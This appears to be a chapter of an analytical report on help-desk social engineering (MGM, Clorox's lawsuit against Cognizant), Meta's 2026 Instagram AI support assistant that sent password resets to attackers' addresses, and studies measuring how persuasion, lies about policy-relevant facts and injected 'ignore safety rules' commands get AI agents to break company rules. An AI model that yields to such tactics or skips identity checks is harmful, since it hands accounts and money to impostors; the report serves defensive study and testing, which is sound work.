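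An often repeated account of the MGM attack is unconfirmed. On 12 September vx-underground, an online archive of malware, wrote on X that the ransomware group ALPHV had found an employee on LinkedIn and called the help desk, and that a "10-minute conversation" had defeated a company worth almost $34 billion. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *MGM Data Breach Linked to Vishing* is one of the pages that repeated this account. On 14 September ALPHV published a statement saying it had not previously claimed the attack, publicly or privately. Dissent (2023), in *AlphV responds to MGM incident and sloppy reporting*, asked the group whether the LinkedIn story was true, got no answer, and called the story "unconfirmed and possibly refuted".

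ALPHV's denial is little more reliable than the original claim, since the group was trying to extort MGM at the time. There is better evidence that someone deceived the help desk. A security executive familiar with the investigation described a social engineering breach of the IT help desk, according to The Star's *MGM Resorts hackers broke in after tricking IT service desk* (2023). Hornbuckle confirmed the main point at an industry conference in October. He said MGM had one call centre for ordinary problems such as a broken machine and another for its technical staff, and "that's the layer that got engineered" (the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘Corporate terrorism at its finest’* (2023)).

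It is established that someone deceived a support desk, but not that it took ten minutes or involved LinkedIn. MGM has not said what the caller knew or which checks the worker made. Hornbuckle did say that the call centre's process needed to be rethought, which suggests MGM saw a fault in its procedure and not only in one worker's conduct. His description also points to a risk with help desks for technical staff, whose callers are likely to have the most powerful accounts in the company.

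MGM Resorts (2023) told investors that the attack would reduce its properties' operating earnings by about $100 million, and that it had incurred less than $10 million in one-time costs, including consultants and lawyers. Occupancy in September was 88%, down from 93% a year earlier, partly because guests could not book through the website and apps. MGM expected its insurance to cover the losses. The criminals obtained the names, contact details, dates of birth and driving licence numbers of some people who were customers before March 2019, and Social Security or passport numbers for a smaller group.

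MGM caused some of the disruption itself by switching off many systems to protect its data. Hornbuckle said that the criminals then shut down the rest. ALPHV gave a similar order of events, and said that it had encrypted more than 100 of MGM's servers on 11 September, after MGM had begun its own shutdown. Deceiving a single support desk could close down the booking system because, once an intruder controls the identity provider, a company may no longer know which logins are genuine. Turning systems off is then one of the few safe responses left.

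MGM paid no ransom. Hornbuckle explained that by the third day the company had worked out how to recover, and that recovery would take as long even with the attackers' decryption keys. A payment would not necessarily have prevented MGM's $100 million in losses. Caesars reportedly paid $15 million to keep data from leaking, and its operations had never stopped, so comparing the two companies' figures does not show that paying was cheaper.

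### Scattered Spider

Journalists and security companies attribute many of these attacks to Scattered Spider, their name for a loose set of people. Sources disagree about how these people relate to the ransomware gangs whose software appears in the same attacks. The National Cybersecurity Alliance described Scattered Spider as a subgroup of ALPHV. In 404 Media's *SIM Swappers Are Working Directly with Ransomware Gangs Now*, two anonymous sources in the security industry instead described a partnership between ALPHV, which they placed in Eastern Europe, and English-speaking members of "the Comm", a wide network that includes SIM swappers and people who commit physical violence.

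Such a partnership would suit both sides. Ransomware gangs have the software and the experience of extortion, but they need callers who sound like American or British employees. SIM swappers had spent years persuading phone carriers' support workers to transfer phone numbers, and the same skills work on a help desk. A ransom like the one Caesars reportedly paid is also far more than the SEC's impostor earned from SIM swaps.

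These attacks remain difficult to attribute. A representative of Scattered Spider reportedly told TechCrunch that it was behind the MGM attack, but ALPHV replied that the person who took control of MGM had not spoken to any journalist. ALPHV also argued that the methods analysts use to identify the group are public and easy to imitate. The argument was self-serving, but it is fair for help desk calls, which need a telephone and a plausible story. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) treats the Clorox caller as a member of Scattered Spider, though no group has claimed that attack.

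### Marks and Spencer and the Co-op

In April 2025 attackers hit two large British retailers, Marks and Spencer (M&S) and the Co-op. Executives of both companies answered MPs' questions on 8 July. The House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) lists M&S's chairman, Archie Norman, among the witnesses.

M&S told the MPs that attackers first got in on 17 April by impersonating someone, and that a third party was involved. M&S discovered the intrusion two days later and estimated its loss at £300 million, according to Beyond the Vote, a site that summarises parliamentary hearings. Trium Cyber's *The House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee* (2026), an insurance firm's summary of the session, links the attack to Scattered Spider and to DragonForce, a ransomware operation. Impersonation through a third party resembles the Caesars attack, but it does not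 establish that anyone called a help desk.

Norman would not tell the MPs directly whether M&S had paid a ransom. The Grocer quotes him as saying that companies should ask what they would get for the money once their systems are compromised. Hornbuckle had considered the same question at MGM and decided that the company would get very little for paying.

The Co-op also lost members' data, but it contained the attack by quickly separating its systems. Its executives told the MPs that it had rehearsed for such an attack. Hornbuckle had drawn a similar lesson from MGM's experience, saying that a company should build its systems so that intruders who "get into one" do not "get into all". Single sign-on makes this harder because it lets one login reach many systems. A company can still limit the damage by giving each employee access to few applications and asking for the second factor again before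 anything sensitive.

M&S called the attack "highly sophisticated and targeted". Companies that have lost customers' data have an obvious reason to describe their attackers this way, as Sony's finance chief did in 2026. Clorox was suing its help desk, so it described an attack by callers reportedly from the same group in the opposite terms.

### The calls to Clorox's help desk

Cognizant, a large IT services company, had run Clorox's help desk since 2013. In July 2025, Clorox sued Cognizant in a California court over calls the desk answered on 11 August 2023. The complaint includes partial transcripts of recorded calls, so more is known about what the workers said than in any of the other corporate cases. However, Clorox chose the extracts, and the complaint gives only its side.

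Since January 2023, the worker had been required to send callers to MyID, Clorox's tool for verifying identity and resetting passwords. If a caller could not use it, the worker had to ask for the caller's MyID username and manager's name. After a reset, the worker had to email both the employee and the manager.

In the first call, the hacker asked for a new password for an employee's Okta account. The worker asked him to connect to the company's network through the VPN. He said he had no password for that either, and the worker offered to provide one. According to The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*, the worker reset both passwords without checking who was calling. The hacker then said his Microsoft second factor was not working, and the worker reset that too.

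Two more calls about the same employee followed that day. Workers reset the employee's Microsoft second factor and Okta login again, and changed the phone number that received the employee's texted codes. Clorox says that the workers never verified anything and never sent the emails.

The hacker used the first employee's access mainly to search the network for a better target, found someone who worked in IT security, and called twice more as that person. The workers again reset the login and second factors, and this second account gave the hacker privileged access. Twitter's attackers had also moved on from their first login this way, but they had to trick the next employee too, while the Clorox hacker only had to call the same help desk again.

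The transcripts show polite workers trying to give good service. *After $380M hack, Clorox sues its "service desk" vendor* (Anderson, 2025) quotes one in which the worker tells the hacker "I'm extremely sorry for the long hold", reads out a new password and offers to stay on the line while he tries it, which would have been good service if the caller had been a genuine employee.

Maxie Reynolds, a social engineering specialist not involved in the case, told Reuters that a fair judgement would require the full transcripts. But she said that if the hackers only had to ask, "that's not social engineering" but negligence. She also thought the callers' simple approach did not prove they lacked skill, because they had tried what usually works. A more elaborate story would have given the worker more to doubt.

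Clorox says it discovered the intrusion after three hours, but had to take its systems offline, pause manufacturing and process orders by hand. Products ran short in shops, and its sales volume over the following six months was 6% lower. It puts the damage at $380 million, of which $49 million went on repairs and investigation and most of the rest was lost business. It is also seeking punitive damages, and has already recovered $100 million from insurers.

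### The lawsuit

Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it had reasonably performed, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. It also called Clorox's defences "inept". In its public statement, Cognizant did not deny that its workers reset the logins. It argued that a few wrongly reset accounts should not have been able to stop production at a company of Clorox's size.

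This argument has some merit, because the help desk did not decide how much of Clorox's network one account could access. But Clorox also says Cognizant failed to deactivate certain accounts and restore data properly after the calls. If the case goes to trial, a court may have to decide how much of the $380 million to attribute to the resets, the slow recovery and the design of the network.

In March 2026 a judge dismissed Clorox's claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the case continue (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). Clorox had accused Cognizant of lying when it said its workers followed the procedure.

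How much Clorox can recover depends largely on the 2013 contract, which capped the damages either company could claim and excluded indirect losses, such as lost sales. According to *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*, a note by the law firm Hunton, these limits did not apply to gross negligence or to certain duties concerning data. The court declined to strike out the $380 million claim at this early stage, but it has not decided whether Clorox's allegations are true.

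California law describes gross negligence as a lack of even scant care, or an extreme departure from ordinary conduct. This explains why Clorox's complaint says that Cognizant "failed to show even scant care" and "was not duped by any elaborate ploy". If the hacker had told a sophisticated lie, the workers' mistake would look like ordinary negligence, and the cap might apply. Clorox, whose network the attack brought down, therefore gains by showing that the attack was easy.

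### The worker, the contractor and the client

The individual workers are the least convincing place to put the blame. According to the complaint, all five calls succeeded, and Anderson notes that more than one worker took them. If each call had an independent chance of success p, the chance of five successes in a row would be p⁵. For that to be even as likely as a coin toss, p has to be about 87%:

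0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50

The calls were not fully independent, since one worker may have taken several of them, and whoever wrote the complaint had no reason to mention calls that failed. Even so, the pattern looks more like workers routinely skipping the check than an isolated lapse. Workers who do this will usually get away with it, because impostors are rare and genuine callers appreciate the speed.

A contractor's managers could notice and correct this, but a liability cap gives them less reason to. Suppose a stricter check would reduce the yearly chance of a $380 million attack by one percentage point, and the contract limits the contractor's liability to $5 million. The check is then worth $3.8 million a year to the client (1% of $380 million) but only $50,000 to the contractor, which also has to pay for the longer calls. The cap and the one percentage point are invented, but any cap well below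 the client's possible loss has this effect.

The gap is smaller in practice, because a contractor can lose customers after a public failure and courts may not enforce the cap. Cognizant warned investors in its *Form 10-Q* (2026) that its contractual limits might not hold in every case, and that it keeps a significant part of the risk through its insurance deductibles. The warning is general, but the Clorox ruling is a good example of what it covers. If Clorox eventually wins, contractors will have a stronger reason to enforce checks, and will probably charge more for help desks.

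The client is responsible for the procedure and for finding out whether anyone follows it. Clorox's procedure was better than what the help desk actually did, but its fallback was still knowledge-based verification. A manager's name is often visible on a professional networking site and usernames usually follow a pattern, so a hacker who had prepared both answers might have passed even with a careful worker. The required email to the manager was the stronger part of the procedure, since it could have exposed the first reset before the hacker moved on to the second employee. But the worker had to send it, and Clorox could presumably have had its systems send it automatically.

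Clorox's service desk manager met Cognizant's team every week, and Cognizant repeatedly assured Clorox that the service desk workers were following the rules. James Patto, an Australian technology lawyer interviewed by Information Age, said such meetings were necessary but not sufficient. "You can outsource the function, but not the risk," he said. He also said that social engineering attacks on offshore call centres had increased markedly.

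Clorox would have learned more from test calls than it did from the meetings. A company can test its own help desk much as the Princeton researchers tested phone carriers, by having a tester pose as an employee who has agreed to take part and counting how often help desk workers reset the login. The attacks in this section don't show how often impostors succeed, because attacks come to light only when they work, and nobody publishes the number of impostors who were turned away.

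A company needs a fair number of test calls before a good result is strong evidence. A desk that wrongly resets one account in ten would still pass five test calls in a row 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), and 30 in a row about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). So 30 clean calls are good evidence that the failure rate is below 10%, but a patient attacker could still get through a desk that fails 5% of the time. A bad result is informative much sooner, and two or three test calls would probably have exposed the problem at a desk like the one in Clorox's complaint.

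The client can also decide which accounts the contractor's workers can reset. If Clorox had blocked the help desk from resetting its IT security employees' accounts, as Okta advised for administrators a month later, the last two calls would have failed no matter how little the workers asked the caller.

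## 2026: Instagram accounts taken through Meta's AI support assistant

For about six weeks in the spring of 2026, Meta's AI support agent for Instagram sent password resets for other people's accounts to email addresses chosen by attackers. The attackers exploited a missing check in software, whereas Clorox, according to its complaint, had relied on help desk workers who never checked who was calling. As many as 20,225 people may have lost control of their Instagram accounts.

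### What Meta let the assistant do

Meta's customer support had been poor for years, which is partly why some locked-out users paid outsiders to reach Meta employees through the Oops channel. In December 2025, Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) announced that the company was testing an AI support assistant, first on Facebook, that could help people recover accounts, update settings and manage their profiles. Meta also said that its recovery systems had become better at recognising an owner's usual devices and login locations, and that owners could now verify their identity with a selfie video. It reported that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts in the US and Canada had risen by more than 30% that year, but did not give the rate itself.

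On 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) released the assistant widely on Facebook and Instagram. It promised help with account problems "from start to finish" and replies typically in under five seconds. The assistant could at first reset passwords and update profile settings on Facebook, and Meta said it would do so "in the future, on Instagram". Meta's product page, *Customer support*, also lists changing a user's contact information.

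Helping someone who is already logged in change the account's password adds little risk, because they have at least shown that they can get into the account. But Meta had also begun offering the assistant to people who could not log in to Facebook or Instagram and had not yet given any evidence that the account was theirs. Meta started with select cases in the United States and Canada.

In the same announcement, Meta said that people would keep making its riskiest decisions about content, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts. It did not say the same about account recovery, although giving an account to the wrong person can hurt the owner as much as disabling it by mistake.

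### Resets sent to the attackers' own addresses

The attackers took over accounts without needing the owner's password, phone or inbox. They named an account, claimed it was theirs and asked the assistant to use a new email address. The reset email went to that address, and they chose a new password and logged in.

Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video of the method, which pro-Iranian hackers released on Telegram. The attacker in the video seems to have made the connection appear to come from near the owner's home town, presumably because Meta's recovery systems considered familiar locations. Location is weak evidence of identity, since many people name their home town on their profiles and common privacy software can disguise where a connection comes from. The owner's usual device would have been harder to imitate, but either Meta did not check the device in these conversations or an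 unfamiliar one did not stop the reset.

In the video, the assistant also sent a one-time code to the new address before the attacker could reset the password. The code proved only that the attacker could read an inbox they had just supplied. A code is evidence of ownership only if the company sends it to an address or phone that was linked to the account before the request. Mat Honan's attackers exploited a similar flaw at Amazon in 2012, when they verified themselves with a card they had added.

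Some honest owners must have made the same request, because they had lost both the password and the old inbox.

According to press reports, the assistant attached the new address to the victim's account. Meta later wrote only that its system had sent a reset link to that address. The attacker got in either way, but if the address on the account did change, later security warnings may have gone to the attacker too.

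### From April to June

The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) gives 17 April as the date of the breach and 31 May as the date Meta discovered it, 44 days later. However, *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that 404 Media found, from messages in Telegram groups, that the flaw had existed for several months. That is hard to fit with Meta's dates, because even the March release came only ten weeks before the discovery. Meta may have missed the earliest resets, or people in the groups may have exaggerated how long they had known.

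On Sunday 31 May, instructions spread through several Telegram channels. Meta says that on the same day it discovered the attacks, disabled the tool, removed the faulty code from service and cancelled the reset links the tool had already sent. The timing suggests that Meta learned of the attacks from the publicity rather than from its own monitoring.

In March, Meta had described an AI system that stopped a takeover by detecting the combination of a login from a new location, a new password and edits to the profile. Attackers who imitated the owner's location would have removed the first sign. The password change would have looked like an ordinary recovery because it came through Meta's own support tool.

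The public learned of the attacks mainly through a few prominent Instagram accounts. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first report, named those of the Obama White House, the cosmetics chain Sephora and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force, John Bentivegna. Hackers briefly posted pro-Iranian images and messages on the Obama White House and Bentivegna accounts. Jane Wong, a former Meta researcher, wrote that someone appeared to have changed her password without her knowledge.

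Meta confirmed that someone had hacked the dormant Obama White House account but disputed that they had used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. The Telegram account that posted the instructional video also linked to pictures of the defaced accounts. This connects the video to the defacements but does not show how the hackers got into the Obama White House account. Meta has not said how else they might have done it.

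Other attackers wanted short handles, as Honan's attackers did in 2012. The stolen names included common forenames and the names of countries. The hackers behind the video claimed that the handles they took were worth more than half a million dollars. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reports that some changed hands within minutes and that such names can sell for six-figure sums. Sellers have reason to quote high prices, but the trade helps explain why people who knew the method might have kept it quiet for weeks, since Meta was bound to close the hole once the instructions were public.

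On Monday 1 June, Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the company had fixed the problem. The next day more users reported losing their accounts, and people in the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked. These reports do not necessarily contradict Stone. Some owners may have discovered an earlier theft only on Tuesday. Meta had also put every potentially affected account behind a compulsory security check, which may have locked some owners out. The people on Telegram were selling stolen handles, so they had a reason to say that more were coming.

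Several victims told 404 Media that they could not reach a human. CPO Magazine quotes a user who spent six hours looking for one and got four broken links in a row from Meta's AI support. In 2015, Brian Krebs was at least able to reach a PayPal supervisor by phone.

### How many accounts, and where

On 5 June, Meta began notifying state authorities. It told Maine that the breach had affected 20,225 people, 30 of them in the state. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, reported 37 potentially affected users there.

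According to the letter, Meta counted an account if someone reset its password through the support tool, its owner had not turned on two-factor authentication, and an unauthorised person had probably got in. Meta called the Nebraska figure an upper bound because some of the people who got in may have been the real owners. This is plausible, since the faulty tool would also have helped an owner who had lost access to an old inbox.

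Some reports presented the upper bound as a minimum. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, first reported the total and said that Meta had notified "at least 20,225 people". The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* described the total as both an upper bound and a minimum. SecurityWeek read the filing correctly and explained that the true number could be smaller.

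Meta did not say which countries the 20,225 people live in. Claim Depot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) places them all in the United States, but Maine's form asks only for the total number of persons affected, with no limit to one country. The state figures suggest that most of them live elsewhere. Maine and Nebraska together have about 3.4 million people, or 1% of the US population, and 67 affected users. If the rest of the country had the same rate, the US total would be

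67 / 0.01 = 6,700

If all 20,225 lived in the United States, Maine and Nebraska should have had about 200 of them. Chance alone would not produce a gap that large. The two states may have fewer of the accounts that thieves want, but that would explain the gap only if their rate were as low as a third of the national one.

The total is therefore probably worldwide. In March, however, Meta had offered the assistant to logged-out users only in the United States and Canada, and at the same rate Canada would add only about 800 people. If the total is worldwide, either Meta had extended the service to other countries by May, as it had said it soon would, or attackers used it against accounts whose owners lived outside the two countries.

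Even half of Meta's figure would be far larger than EA's estimate of fewer than 50 accounts or the 130 that attackers targeted at Twitter. The attackers at EA had to find a worker who would give in. At Instagram, the same request apparently worked on any account without a second factor, so the attackers were limited mainly by how many requests they chose to make.

### Whether two-factor authentication stopped the attack

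Early reports disagreed about how the attackers got past two-factor authentication. The Decoder wrote that they had bypassed it entirely, and Quartz (2026) also described the flaw as a way around it. Tangermann wrote that changing the email address allowed the attackers to complete two-factor authentication. CPO Magazine reported that some victims described something similar.

Meta wrote in its letter to Nebraska that the person who reset the password could log in only if the owner had not enabled two-factor authentication. The hackers who released the video also said their method had failed on every account with a second factor. Their agreement with Meta is the best available evidence that two-factor authentication protected accounts. Meta had an interest in making the damage look limited, but the hackers were showing off their method and would have gained by claiming that it worked on those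 accounts too.

The one-time code probably caused some of the confusion. It was part of the password reset, but a viewer who sees an attacker receive it by email and type it in could easily take it for the account's second factor. Logging in to an account with two-factor authentication would have required another code.

Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* gives another likely reason. Attackers could request password resets even for accounts with two-factor authentication. The owner of such an account might therefore have received alarming messages, or found that the old password no longer worked, and concluded that the attacker had got past the second factor. Wong's post, for example, mentions a changed password and a failed login, which an owner could see whether or not the attacker got in.

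Meta's count of 20,225 accounts excludes those with a second factor by definition, so it cannot show whether attackers took over any of them. Meta could help by publishing how many protected accounts had their passwords reset and whether anyone then logged in to them from an unfamiliar device. Without those figures, it remains possible that some of the victims who reported a bypass lost their accounts in another way during the same weeks.

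The second factor was more effective here than in most of the earlier cases. Support workers had overridden it for Clorox's hacker and for the impostor who took Nicolas Lellouche's account, but at Instagram the reset replaced only the password. The assistant either could not remove a second factor or did not do so for these attackers. So even a texted code, the weakest option Instagram offers, would probably have protected the victims.

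### A persuaded assistant or a missing check

In its letter, Meta blamed ordinary software. "The tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended," the company wrote, but because of a bug in "a separate code path", the system did not check that the requester's email address matched the one on the account. The system then sent reset links to addresses it should have rejected.

Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, gave Krebs on Security a different explanation. He said AI support agents are as eager to help as human workers, whom attackers can deceive into granting access, and just as open to persuasion and trickery. Cybersecurity experts who spoke to Reuters took a similar view, according to Inside Retail's *How the Sephora Instagram hack exposed Meta’s AI weakness*.

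A plain request worked on thousands of accounts, which looks much more like a missing check than like thousands of successful deceptions. The attacker in the video made a short, polite request, with no sad story, claim of authority or attempt to confuse the software. If the attacks had depended on persuasion, the assistant would have granted or refused requests depending on their wording, and attackers would have swapped tips about which stories worked, as they do about human support workers. The published descriptions mention neither refusals nor such tips, although the video was made to advertise the method, so some requests may have been refused without anyone publishing it.

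The attack's failure against two-factor authentication also supports Meta's explanation. The hackers admitted that they could not take over accounts with a second factor. If they could have talked the assistant into anything, they would presumably have asked it to remove that factor too. Talking to the assistant did not get them past this check, which Meta's login system made separately.

Goldin made his comparison by 1 June, four days before Meta's letter, so he did not have the company's explanation. His warning doesn't seem to describe what went wrong at Instagram, but it may still be right about other companies' AI support agents, particularly where the language model itself decides whether a customer has proved their identity.

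The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described the attack more accurately. He wrote on the day after the discovery that it "hardly even qualifies as a prompt infection", apparently meaning prompt injection. In prompt injection, a language model is given text as data but follows it as an instruction, as when an attacker hides a command in a document that the software has to summarise. Here the attackers asked a support tool for a password reset, which it was designed to provide, without hiding anything.

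Willison advised against connecting a support bot to a system in a way that lets one request take over an account. This is compatible with Meta's explanation. If the email check had worked, the assistant could only have sent a link to an address already on the account, as an ordinary forgotten-password page does, and a stranger would have gained nothing by asking. Without the check, the assistant could send the link to a stranger's address, which was enough for a takeover. This made the recovery tool a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

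Meta's claim that the tool "worked properly" is still too generous. Earlier in the same letter, the company wrote that the vulnerability was in "an AI-assisted account recovery system". Whether the tool worked depends on which parts of that system count as the tool, a distinction users had no way to see. The part that holds the conversation and passes on an email address may well have done what its designers intended. But if the tool also includes the part that sends the reset, it failed at the most important thing a recovery tool does.

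Apple, PayPal and EA had each blamed their workers, but Meta said the fault was in the system behind its assistant, not in the assistant itself. Meta was promoting the assistant as an improvement in customer support, so a bug in other code was the less embarrassing explanation. The other evidence still mostly supports that explanation, but only Meta has seen the code and the full record of the conversations.

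Those conversations could still show a secondary failure. Even with a defective console, a human worker might have become suspicious when asked to move a former president's White House account to an unknown email address. Nobody outside Meta knows whether the assistant had any information that would have made such a request look odd, or any way to stop and ask a person.

The calls to US Mobile and to Clorox's help desk suggest that some human workers would have changed the address without checking the requester's identity, though The Next Web assumed that a human worker would have checked. Others would have refused some of the Instagram attackers, and a refusal might have alerted Meta before the end of May.

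Meta has not explained why the check was missing. Its programmers may have written the reset function for a setting where the user's identity had already been confirmed, just as many support consoles assume that the worker has confirmed it. Connecting such a function to a chat that anyone can open would remove that earlier check, even if the function itself stayed the same. This is a guess, but it would explain how each part could seem to work when engineers tested it alone.

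### The fix and its aftermath

Meta promised to fix the check before relaunching the tool, so that the system would compare the email address with the account's existing details before starting any reset. It also began reviewing similar recovery procedures across its other services, which suggests it thought the same mistake could exist elsewhere, even without an AI assistant.

A tool that sends resets only to known addresses cannot help owners who have lost access to those addresses. Meta will have to verify them with a stronger check, such as the selfie video it introduced in 2025, or turn some of them away.

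Meta told Maine that it would formally notify affected users on 19 June, almost three weeks after the discovery, although Instagram had already sent many of them instructions to reset their passwords. Meta did not offer identity theft protection. The attackers could have read private messages, dates of birth, email addresses and phone numbers, but Meta said it did not know what, if anything, they had looked at.

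It is unclear whether Meta had switched the Instagram recovery tool back on by December 2026, but the company continued to expand AI support. In August, Meta (2026) announced that all developers on its platforms should have access to an AI assistant by mid-September. That assistant is a separate product that answers questions about permissions and business verification.

The legal consequences are also uncertain. ClassActionU, a website that recruits people for group lawsuits, has told affected users that they may be eligible to join one against Meta, but its advertisement does not show that anyone has filed a case. The notices to Maine, Nebraska and Vermont were Meta's own disclosures, not regulators' findings that the company broke the law.

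## 2025 and 2026: Tests of whether AI support agents can be deceived

After the Instagram takeovers, Ian Goldin warned that AI support agents were as easy to trick as human workers. Researchers had been testing this since 2025. Their tests cover three failures that are easy to confuse because each ends with the agent helping the wrong person.

Suppose an attacker wants an AI support agent to send someone else's password reset to a new address. The attacker might persuade the language model to break a rule in its instructions, much as callers persuaded phone workers to skip a check. The attacker might instead use prompt injection, hiding a command in an email or web page that the model reads. Or the model may follow its instructions correctly while the software around it misidentifies the attacker as the account's owner. A model that is harder to fool helps against persuasion and prompt injection,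 but not when the software misidentifies the attacker.

### Cialdini's principles

The psychologist Robert Cialdini is known for seven principles of persuasion, such as deference to authority and the wish to stay consistent with earlier commitments. In *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, including Cialdini, tested these principles on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model.

The researchers chose two requests that the model was supposed to refuse: insulting the user and explaining how to make a restricted drug. For each principle and request, they wrote a persuasive prompt and a control prompt that matched it in length, tone and context but left out the principle. They ran each prompt 1,000 times, according to Schneier on Security's *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation*. Seven principles, two requests and two versions make 28 prompts, or 28,000 conversations.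 The model complied in 33.3% of the control conversations and 72.0% of the persuasive ones.

A larger study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, May 2026), used three newer models that reason before they answer: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. These are their makers' smaller and cheaper models, which a company might well choose for customer support. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% across 126,000 conversations about six controlled substances.

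| Principle | GPT-4o mini, insult (2025) | Three newer models, drug request (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 19% to 100% | 47% to 83% |
| Scarcity | 13% to 85% | 54% to 63% |
| Unity | 2% to 47% | 23% to 45% |
| Authority | 32% to 72% | 25% to 35% |
| Liking | 28% to 50% | 19% to 26% |
| Reciprocity | 12% to 23% | 24% to 31% |
| Social proof | 90% to 96% | 57% to 76% |

The researchers warn against reading these figures as a ranking, because much depends on how they worded each prompt. For example, Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance with one request rose from 6% to 66% when the person asking was "your sister" instead of a stranger.

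The gain from persuasion fell from about 39 percentage points in the first study to 16 in the second. The researchers attribute this partly to the first study's inclusion of an easier request, for an insult. But on the drug prompts alone, persuasion had raised GPT-4o mini's compliance by 38 points, from 38.5% to 76.5%, so the insult explains little of the difference. The newer models are probably harder to persuade, though the two studies also used different drugs and scored the answers differently. The newer models' reasoning sometimes mentioned the attempt at persuasion, in one case with the words "the user is trying to butter me up".

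The 2026 study does not show that half of all attempts to persuade a support agent will work. The researchers picked substances that the models sometimes refused to discuss and sometimes discussed. That is a sensible way to detect an effect, since persuasion can change little if a request always fails or always succeeds, but it makes the compliance rates much higher than they would be for a rule the models nearly always follow. Also, no one in these conversations claimed to own an account.

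The commitment result is the most relevant to support work. In 2012, Mat Honan's attackers asked Amazon for something harmless before they asked for access. The first request gave them a card number to use as proof, but a polite, helpful exchange may also have made the second worker's job feel routine. With the language models, an easier request beforehand was enough by itself.

### Agents with a company policy to enforce

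In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues at IBM (2025) tested whether AI customer service agents keep to company rules, such as limits on refunds, when customers try to get around them. They took an existing set of simulated airline and retail tasks and kept or adapted those in which granting the request would break company policy, which gave them 20 airline cases and 30 retail cases. A group of language models played the customer. One picked out the relevant parts of the policy, another planned a deception, a third listed facts to withhold, and a fourth held the conversation for up to 30 turns.

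With GPT-4o playing both customer and agent, the dishonest customer got the forbidden airline change in 70% of attempts. In 85% of cases, at least one of four attempts worked. Persuasion accounts for only part of this, since a simulated customer who just asked, without using any strategy, succeeded 42.5% of the time. Emotional appeals raised that to 50%, while a well-known "jailbreak" prompt, a general-purpose text for getting models to ignore their rules, lowered it to 35%. The most effective strategy was to know the policy and lie about the facts that mattered under it, for example by claiming to have bought insurance. The agent often accepted such claims without looking them up.

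The retail cases are closer to account takeover. The researchers added a rule that the agent must authenticate customers before doing anything sensitive to their accounts, and gave it an authentication tool. An attack counted as successful if the agent took a sensitive action without authenticating the customer.

| Agent | One attempt | At least one of four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.5% | 6.7% |
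| GPT-4o mini | 15.8% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 31.7% | 46.7% |

Nakash and colleagues present this as a failure on a simple rule, which is plainly true of Qwen. But GPT-4o failed in only three of 120 attempts (2.5%), and impostors have succeeded far more often in some test calls to human workers. The comparison is loose, because the Princeton researchers' callers faced real phone companies and these attackers faced a simulation. Still, GPT-4o nearly always required authentication, though it gave way on 70% of airline attempts. A rule to authenticate first leaves less room for argument than a rule about when a ticket qualifies for a refund.

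The researchers also tried three defences, all of which changed the text the agent reads. Telling the agent that policy outranks the customer's wishes did little. Repeating the policy before every reply helped more, especially when the reminder contained only the relevant parts. But even against the best defence, attackers given four attempts still succeeded in more than 80% of cases on average across the five models.

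The test favoured the attacker in several ways, including giving it the full policy. Without the model that analysed the policy, the attacker's success rate on the airline tasks fell from 70% to 55%. The number of cases is small, and all five agents are old by late 2026.

### Results for newer models

The newest and largest test of this kind covers personal agents rather than support agents. Personal agents handle their owner's messages, payments and passwords. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested them in a set of imitation apps, with GPT-5.4 playing a con artist who could only send messages. The con artist might pose as a relative in hospital, ask for a small sum and work up to larger ones. An attack counted as successful if any money moved or any sensitive information leaked. Fraud specialists helped design the 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English.

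All 11 models failed some of the time. The table gives the attacker's success rate for six of them. The last column shows the rate when the attacker also inserted commands for the model into the conversation, such as an order to ignore its safety rules.

| Model | Chinese | English | Chinese, with commands added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | not tested | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 43.1% | 68.8% |
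| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 40.6% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 38.8% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeek v4 | 75.0% | 72.5% | 82.5% |
| Seed 2.0 | 79.4% | 94.4% | 85.6% |

The gap between GPT-6 and GPT-5.4 in Chinese is two tasks out of 160, which is too small to mean anything. When the researchers repeated a few small groups of tasks, success rates typically varied by several points from run to run. But GPT-5.4 did much worse in English than in Chinese, so a company that tests its agent in one language can't assume the result holds in another. Resisting a sad story also seems to be a separate skill from resisting a planted command. Adding commands made most models easier to fool but made Claude Opus 4.6 harder to fool, apparently because it recognised the commands and became more cautious.

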